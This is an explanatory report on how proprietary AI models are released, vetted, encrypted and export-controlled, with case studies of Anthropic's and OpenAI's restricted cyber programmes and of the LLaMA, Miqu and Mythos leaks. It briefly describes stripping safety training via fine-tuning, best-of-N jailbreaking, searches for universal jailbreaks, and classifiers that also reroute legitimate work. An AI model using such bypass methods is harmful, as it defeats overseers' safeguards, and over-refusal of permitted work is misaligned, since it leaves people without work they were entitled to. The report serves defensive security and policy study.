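# Who receives an AI model and under what controls: distribution, access control and encryption for proprietary models and their data

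## What a model owner protects and the forms in which a model can be handed over

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Companies train such models to write text and code, draw pictures or predict the shapes of proteins. Many of the strongest are proprietary, meaning that one company owns the model and sets the terms for its use. The owner has to decide who gets the model, in what form, and how to stop outsiders from copying it or the data behind it. Owners can use tools such as contracts, passwords, encryption and special hardware. Which of these will work depends mostly on whether the recipient gets the model as a file or only receives its answers.

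A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. In a neural network, the design behind today's chatbots, information passes through layers of simple connected units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. During inference, a computer uses the finished model's weights to work out the answer to a question someone sends. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, for example to make a general model better at reading X-rays. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the owner's servers and receive the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, uses these terms in the same senses.

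### What there is to protect

The weights are the obvious thing for a model owner to protect. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the result is a file of numbers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as 405 gigabytes, at one byte for each of its 405 billion weights. An ordinary external hard drive holds more than that. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the owner's permission.

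Training data can include other people's copyrighted works and personal details, so a leak can harm the people in the data as well as the company that collected it.

Know-how covers whatever would help a competitor build a similar model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists training code, configuration settings, measurements that engineers collect during training, and technical papers on the training process. A competitor with this knowledge and enough computers can build a similar model without stealing the weights.

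A model's outputs are hard to protect because the owner sells them and so cannot keep them secret. A competitor can collect these outputs and train another model on them, which developers call distillation.

### Six forms of release

An owner can keep a model secret, publish it, or choose one of several arrangements in between. The table lists six forms, ordered roughly by how much the owner hands over.

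| Form of release | What the recipient sees and can copy | What the recipient can change | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Outsiders see nothing, or chosen samples | Nothing | Watch all use and stop it |
| Selected partners | Answers, or the weights under contract | Nothing in the model, or everything | Cut off an interface; go to court over a file |
| Public API | Answers | Nothing in the model | Log, limit and block use; withdraw the model |
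| Fine-tuning through an API | Answers from an adapted copy | The behaviour of that copy | All of the above; inspect the training examples; delete the copy |
| Customer's premises | The weights, unless a lock hides them | Whatever the locks do not prevent | Let a licence key expire; see little directly |
| Open weights | The weights | Everything | Nothing that recalls existing copies |

When a model is used only internally, outsiders may not know it exists. Solaiman lists Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher as publicly known examples, and says the public gets a poor idea of such systems because the company picks the samples. Outsiders can copy the weights only by breaking in or getting help from an insider. Protection therefore depends on the owner's own security, which the American research institute RAND grades from SL1 to SL5 by how capable an attacker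 it can withstand.

An owner can give selected partners a copy of a model or only an interface to it. In 2019 OpenAI offered research partners its language model GPT-2 under a non-commercial legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both. A partner with only the interface depends on the owner for every answer, while one with the file can copy it, fine-tune it and pass it on. The owner can punish this under the contract but cannot prevent it. For this reason, Solaiman considers restricted downloads unreliable as a technical barrier, though still an obstacle to casual sharing. Leaks can happen quickly. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, leaked 12 days after the first hosted version opened, while the company was still releasing the model in stages.

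An owner can also restrict some of a model's abilities to selected users and leave the rest public. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards. (The public version is now 5.2, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.) OpenAI gives unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

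A customer of a public API sees only the inputs and outputs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines what happens in between as a hidden procedure, which may combine several models with pre- and post-processing. The owner can replace the model with another version without telling anyone. Outsiders can still infer some details. For example, the research collective EleutherAI used its own testing software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

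The owner can require a login, cap the number of requests, read the traffic, change the rules and close accounts. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, even for customers whose earlier agreements provided for no retention, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). It also routes requests in riskier areas separately, which Anthropic says happens in under 5% of sessions on average. A customer with secrets may find the retention rule harder to accept than the separate routing. Even with this logging, providers have only a narrow view of what customers do downstream, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

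Fine-tuning through an API lets customers change a model that they never hold. The customer uploads examples, and the owner trains a copy of the model on them and keeps that copy on its own servers. The owner can therefore read the examples first and delete the copy later. Reading the examples is not a dependable check, because detecting harmful training data that a user has deliberately disguised is still an unsolved problem, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Zhan and colleagues used a closed model's fine-tuning API to remove the protections that its developer had trained into it, one of several such results collected in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The owner still had the weights, however, and could shut down the altered copy.

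Some customers will not send their data to another company's servers, and some machines, such as the self-driving cars that Shevlane (2022) mentions in *Structured Access*, cannot rely on a network connection. The owner then has to install the model on hardware that the customer controls. If the owner delivers unprotected weights, the customer can technically do everything that someone who downloads open weights can do, and only the contract forbids it. The owner can also no longer monitor the model in use. It can make the software require a licence key that expires, though Shevlane expects this to be less secure than the cloud equivalents. It can also encrypt the weights, tie them to particular hardware, or keep part of the computation on its own servers (split inference). According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, hardware locks and split inference keep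 a delivered model out of the open-weight category because the customer cannot run the whole model independently. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from government agencies, states that the right security set-up depends partly on whether a system runs on premises, in the cloud or across both.

An open-weight release lets anyone download the model's weights, along with a description of its architecture, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces for the model) and enough code to run it. A user can then see the probability that the model gives to every possible next piece of text, whereas a chat user sees only the finished answer. The training data and training code usually stay private, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects the common label "open source" for most such models.

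Recipients of open weights can also remove the owner's safety training. Lermen and colleagues removed it from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing, a figure quoted in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The owner will probably never find out. Tse and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes open models, write that developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source.

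Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but copies on private disks remain. An owner that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it. Licences also do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited this.

Some recipients want a model they can use without involving its owner. OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a government agency can run and fine-tune them on a classified network with no outside connection and no relationship with OpenAI. People have long disagreed about whether such benefits justify the loss of control.

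### From GPT-2 to structured access

Much of the thinking about these forms began with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 and published in stages because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the delay gave researchers time to study each size before the next one appeared. Four academic partners studied how easily the model's text fooled people, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and whether software could detect its text. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, but admitted that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals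 were doing.

Meanwhile, students rebuilt the model. One at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish the result after talking with researchers, but a group at Brown University published theirs. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, dates the Brown replication to August 22, 2019, before OpenAI had released the full model. The Brown researchers worked from OpenAI's published description and open-source materials. OpenAI's team conceded that keeping the largest version secret no longer offered much protection. The episode is good evidence that know-how can be worth as much as weights, at least for a small model, but weaker evidence about today's leading systems, because students do not have hundreds of millions of dollars to repeat the training.

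With GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI instead kept the weights to itself and let approved users reach the model through an API. Shevlane generalized this practice into a theory called structured access, in which controlled, arm's-length interaction limits how people use a system and stops them from escaping those limits by modifying or rebuilding it.

A model is both information and a tool. Owners who control only the information face a bad choice, because a user either knows too little to run the model or knows enough to do anything with it. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive replies and published it without the final code needed to produce text. People could find substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies. An owner who lets people use the tool but withholds the information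 can allow some uses and refuse others.

An owner can apply two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. For example, an owner that wants no medical diagnoses from its model could strip medical text from the training data or turn away users who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls keep people from getting around those decisions. The owner keeps the weights and training code secret, and caps the number of queries so that nobody can cheaply train a copy on the answers. GPT-2's staged release lacked these controls. Its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone could alter them after download, so Shevlane classes the release as selective disclosure. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter essay by Shevlane, connects the theory to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that the effects of a technology become clear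 only once it is too late to reverse them. An owner that has kept the weights can still withdraw the model when the effects appear.

Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others use it. Shevlane also argues that publication would not necessarily help the weak most, since an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on their employer. This reply shows that publication does not reliably spread power, but it does not justify letting the seller set the rules, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 when it both wrote and enforced the rules on permitted applications.

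The usual framework for describing model release is a gradient that Solaiman proposed in 2023. It has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access (a website or app), API access, downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control. The levels are slightly inconsistent, because staged release describes a timetable and the others describe what a recipient can do. GPT-2, for example, moved from "staged" to "downloadable" over several months. Solaiman also placed systems from 2018 to 2022 along the gradient and found that language models with fewer than six billion weights were generally released more openly, while large companies tended to keep their more powerful models closed.

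### Available and accessible

Some people may be unable to use a model even after its owner releases it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability, which is whether the owner has released a component at all, from accessibility, which is whether a given person can do anything with it. They divide accessibility into three parts. Resourcing is the hardware and money a user needs. Technical usability covers interfaces, skills, speed and licence terms. Utility is what the user gets from the model, which depends on factors such as the languages it handles and the length of text it accepts.

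By their figures, running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips if each weight is stored in one byte, or eleven at the original precision of two bytes. Using the longest inputs the model accepts raises that to twelve. At roughly $25,000 each, the chips cost between $200,000 and $300,000, not counting servers or electricity. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, needs eight of the more expensive H200 chips, which cost about $256,000. In early 2025, sending a million tokens (pieces of words) to Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3, so the closed model was more accessible to most people.

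A simple chat page lets researchers with no hardware use a closed model. It also lets criminals with no technical skill use it, although the owner can block them. The price of hardware keeps casual users away from large open models, but it does not stop a company or a government. Casual users can still run smaller models. Solaiman and colleagues note that a distilled version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, with eight billion weights, runs on a personal computer.

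### The MITRE mitigations and encryption

Security teams often use MITRE's ATLAS catalogue to organise this work, and several of its mitigations, or defensive measures, correspond to decisions that a model owner has to make. Under "AI Model Distribution Methods", MITRE warns that placing models on edge devices, such as phones and sensors, can give attackers more to target, and advises owners to consider serving models from the cloud. "Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest" covers the owner's own storage, where only approved users should have access to the training data and few employees should have access to the models in service. Under "Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production", customers should have to prove their identity before using a model, and the owner should monitor their queries for misuse.

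The fourth entry, "Encrypt Sensitive Information", includes AI models among the data to encrypt. MITRE classes it as a technical measure and the other three as policy. The entry is one sentence long and doesn't specify when the encryption should apply. Encryption at rest scrambles a stored file, so a thief who copies the disk without the key gets nothing usable. Encryption in transit does the same for data crossing a network. Encryption in use keeps the weights unreadable to the machine's operator even while the model runs, usually inside a hardware-protected area called an enclave. An owner who installs a model on a customer's premises needs encryption in use most, because the customer operates the machine.

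## Vetting recipients and giving them different levels of access

An owner must decide who may have a model before encrypting it for anyone. The check for a public API is usually slight, often only an email address and a payment method. Anthropic also asks some ordinary users for identity documents to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*.

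Owners check recipients more thoroughly when a model could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. Defenders and attackers often send the same request, so the owner has to look at who is asking. For example, a hospital's security team may want a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to find out how serious the flaw is, and a criminal would want the same code. Several developers now run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted recipients models or model abilities that the public does not get.

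### The steps of vetting

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* details the steps in a scheme of the same name, which relaxes the cybersecurity restrictions on Anthropic's strongest models. The scheme has three tiers. Defense Access is for everyday security work. Red Team Access is for attacking an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. Specialized Access is for doing the same to critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks.

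An administrator applies once for the whole organisation and describes what its security team does. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team decisions. Two days is enough to check a company's documents but probably not to learn how it behaves.

Identity checks tie an account to a real person or company, so Anthropic has someone to ban or sue. An individual shows a passport or other physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks don't establish what the recipient intends to do, and they can't guarantee that the same person will still be using the account next month.

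**Affiliation and track record.** People applying on behalf of an organisation should use an account on its email domain, and those who reach Claude through a cloud provider must prove that they administer the cloud account. For Red Team Access, a security-testing firm also needs evidence such as a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability or membership of a recognised industry body. Anthropic prefers records that it can look up in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A good record is evidence of skill and of a reputation to lose, but it is weaker evidence of honesty, and a dishonest applicant with more skill could do more damage.

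Anthropic normally approves applicants only for work on their own systems. A consultancy serving clients needs separate approval for each service, and its own staff must run the model and review the results before clients see them. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let the applicant's customers prompt the model themselves. It cannot verify an applicant's stated use in advance, but it can later compare the applicant's traffic with that stated use.

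**Contract terms.** Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier. Applicants must attest to their own security, which for the two higher tiers includes background checks on staff, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. An attestation is only the applicant's word, but a false one gives Anthropic grounds to end the agreement.

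**Credentials.** Many customers connect their software to a model with an API key, which works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use the account. Defense Access customers must currently replace their keys every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 they may not use API keys at all. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement, in which a program proves its identity through a service the customer already uses, such as its cloud provider, and receives a credential that soon expires. This gives a thief little time to use a stolen credential, but it helps much less if the thief controls the machine that requests new ones.

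Anthropic also caps the number of people who can use the higher tiers at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. In its developer console, an organisation that goes over the cap loses the extra access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

Some misuse is visible only in logs of many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Any one variation may look like an innocent mistake. Logs also help with stolen accounts, because a thief using a vetted customer's account has already got past the identity checks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attempted misuse involved stolen customer credentials, and that this is hard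 to detect without monitoring traffic. However, logging cannot undo a harmful answer the model gave before the misuse was detected.

**Renewal and revocation.** Anthropic's rules for the programme set no expiry date for approvals. Anthropic can tighten the conditions for people already approved, as it is doing with the December deadline, but a fixed renewal date would be a better way to catch a company that has changed hands or a tester who has changed jobs. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. This ends future use, but the recipient keeps every answer already received.

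### Limits by region and ownership

Anthropic and OpenAI offer their services only in listed countries. A company based elsewhere can easily get around this by opening a subsidiary in a listed country. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore also barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China.

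Model owners can check location through network addresses, payment details and company registers, but each has gaps. A network address shows where a connection enters the internet, which may be far from the user. Registers list the legal shareholders, who may be acting for someone else, and a 50% threshold misses an investor who has a great deal of influence with 40%. An ownership check also can't stop an approved customer from reselling access. People have used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in bulk and train competing models on them, despite the regional ban.

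For its cyber programme, Anthropic adds a more flexible test. A version of the *Cyber Verification Program* from October 2026 lists reasons for turning an organisation down, including the laws it operates under and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to other uses or compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This kind of judgement can identify a risk from the investor with a 40% stake. But an honest applicant in a country whose laws raise concern can't tell beforehand whether it will pass, and can do little about a rejection.

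### One model at two levels

Anthropic's current system grew out of Project Glasswing, which it announced on April 7, 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Mozilla, for example, used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

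The first group had between 40 and about 50 organisations, according to press accounts. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This brought the total to roughly 200. The additions included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

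Later in June Anthropic offered these partners Mythos 5 as an upgrade and launched the public version, Fable 5. The main difference between them is the classifiers, separate AI systems that check Fable's traffic for possible misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Fable also gives weaker answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a commentary on the launch.

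For Mythos, Anthropic removes restrictions field by field. A Glasswing partner received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers. For biologists, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry classifiers and leave the cybersecurity ones in place. Someone vetted as a security tester therefore doesn't get help with biological viruses.

At launch, Anthropic put the share of sessions diverted to the weaker model at under 5%. That is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or exploits. A biologist would have been diverted far more often, because most requests related to biology and chemistry went to the weaker model at launch. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that legitimate work would sometimes be rerouted too.

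How well the system works depends on the classifiers, because anyone who gets past them is in effect using Mythos. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting around the safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use them at scale. The classifiers also don't help if someone steals the weights, since the thief would have no reason to run the classifiers.

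Version 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, has the same design. Organisations can apply for Mythos through a cybersecurity or a life sciences programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. Someone who doesn't need the restricted subjects loses very little by using the public version. The 5% figure is from version 5 and may not hold for 5.2, which followed months of changes to the safeguards.

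Anthropic keeps Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days. During that time, its employees can read a conversation only if it has been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. The few approved reviewers cannot export or copy the text, and a log they cannot alter records each time they view it. After the 30 days, Anthropic automatically deletes the data, except in rare cases such as a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep it.

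For customers who want more privacy than this, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, developed with more than 100 customers. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic runs its automated monitoring there. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. But according to Anthropic's pages for Mythos and the cyber programme, the arrangement is still forthcoming, and some customers can keep an exemption from retention in the meantime. The cyber programme normally requires a person to review what the automated system flags, and it is unclear how this will work when the customer holds the records.

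### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI introduced its own initiative, Daybreak, in May 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026) and divided access into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models OpenAI trained specifically for security work.

| Level | What it allows | Who may apply |
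|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |
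| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | General models without the cybersecurity filters | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Specially trained cybersecurity models | Organisations and individuals |

OpenAI trained separate models because removing the filters did little to enable the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often its models carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue access, the same model completed only 2.0%, because the model itself had been trained to refuse such requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Daybreak Red model, completed 95.0%. The test covers only advanced requests, so Blue may make a bigger difference to routine work like analysing malware.

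After the extra training, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. The training also left OpenAI with a second set of dangerous weights to guard, and anyone who stole them would have a model already trained not to refuse.

OpenAI's checks resemble Anthropic's. The company verifies identities, monitors use, restricts what people may do and has them sign legal attestations. Since September 1, 2026, it has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that a thief can't copy remotely. Security companies and consultancies such as Cloudflare and Accenture can build the models into services for their customers, but access to the models stays with the approved partner, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted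 hands* (2026).

OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 2026. The company says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI planned to start with a small number of approved customers because of the damage the model could do in the wrong hands.

### The Mythos incident of April 2026

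On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first restricted release, without authorization since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named.

One member of the Discord group that got access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access through that job. The group then guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices exposed in a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, so it needed no sophisticated attack. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that members told Bloomberg they had used Mythos to build simple websites,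 and that one claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the incident had affected its own systems. This wording suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic learned of the group from outside. Monitoring might well have missed the group, since a system designed to detect cyberattacks is unlikely to flag someone building a website.

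Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners carefully, but the group came in through a supplier, and vetting partners does not check a supplier's staff. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access too. He also said that if a random forum had got in, China already had as well, but this was a guess, given without evidence of such a breach. His point about the number of people with access is more useful, because an owner that approves 40 companies is also trusting everyone to whom those companies and its own suppliers give access.

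Anthropic now requires several controls that would have made the group's task harder, including named users, a cap on the number of users and credentials that expire quickly. But these controls apply to customers in the cyber programme, and the contractor was not a customer.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

The forum group could use Mythos but never had its weights. Two earlier leaks involved the weights themselves.

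In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. It offered them for non-commercial research to academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories, reviewed each application separately, and gave the files to the applicants it approved. About a week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the models through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other. Meta asked hosting sites to take copies down, which worked against some websites but not against BitTorrent, because it has no central copy to delete. Meta continued to approve researchers after the leak.

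Mistral, a French developer, had a similar experience in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and people who tried it noticed that it was strong and behaved much like Mistral's own models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was compressed and had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise its model or trace a leak. A watermark can support a complaint against the customer but cannot stop anyone from running the file. Mensch did not demand the model's removal, and suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral.

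Meta and Mistral could still refuse later applications, end contracts or sue any leaker they could identify, but they could not recall the leaked copies. Mistral lost less than it might have, mainly because it had already moved on to newer models.

Anthropic was in a much better position because it could close the accounts, cut off the vendor, move the model or turn it off altogether. It suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, when a US export-control order took effect. But it could not take back the answers the group had already received. This hardly matters for simple websites, but a list of unpatched flaws in a bank's software would have stayed dangerous until the bank fixed them. An owner also has to notice an intruder before it can cut them off, and this group had access for two weeks.

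### Who gets left out

Critics complain that vetting favours large, established companies. Microsoft, Apple and Google were among the first to get Mythos Preview, and Anthropic did not publish a full list of partners. Tech Brew noted that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects critical systems in the United States, was not among the partners. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) had earlier argued more broadly that companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute for independent research, partly because the company chooses who takes part.

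The published rules partly support the complaint. An in-house team that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access can meet one requirement with a recognised security certificate, the cybersecurity section of its annual report or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. A small testing firm without industry credentials needs a business registration at least one year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A researcher working alone cannot get Red Team Access, however good their record. People outside the programmes also get more refusals. Many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

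The developers reply that they are widening access as fast as they safely can. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, which has the two-day target. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and OpenAI argues that its partner companies bring the benefits to organisations that could not run such models themselves.

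Credits help people who cannot afford the models, but not people who fail the vetting. The partner schemes help small organisations by making them customers of larger ones, which is close to what the critics object to.

The April incident gives the developers a better argument. Every new recipient is another possible source of leaks, and someone working alone has no employer to vouch for them or secure their devices. This justifies some caution, but it doesn't clearly justify barring individuals from the higher tiers. One person with a verified identity and a fully logged account is easier to monitor than a team of 75. OpenAI already gives approved individuals access to Daybreak Red.

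## Government rules on who may receive a model

A developer may need its government's permission to serve a customer, even one it has vetted thoroughly. The United States requires this permission mainly through export controls, which were designed for goods such as machine tools and computer chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

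### How export control works

The regulations cover goods, software and technology, where "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending or taking any of these out of the country is an export. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States, the law also treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Under this rule, a chip company that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in its California office exports them to India. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

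A "release" under the deemed-export rule has to reveal the technology itself. BIS explained in 2016 that neither briefly seeing an item nor having potential access to a technology is necessarily a release, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

BIS can impose a new control by publishing a rule or, more quickly, by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China, often before publishing a broader restriction.

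### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first export control on model weights. The control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and exempted published weights.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The government therefore had no control specifically on model weights a year later, when it became worried about what the newest models could do.

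The rule would have done little about those models anyway. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains that weights are the part of an AI system that fits export law best, because the file is itself the technology. But API customers never receive the file, so a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

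### The order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily let the government examine powerful models before release. The White House's text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section on new models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. This clause limits only what officials can do under the order, so the Commerce Department kept its existing powers under export law, which it used ten days later.

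On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. On June 12, the company received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. It made no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic turned both models off for everyone the same day because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. Its checks for regional limits were little help, because a French engineer in Boston has the same kind of network address as an American next door. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

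On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This small group therefore regained access to Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, while the public version remained unavailable. The order lasted 18 days. The department withdrew all of it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

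### Is using a model an export?

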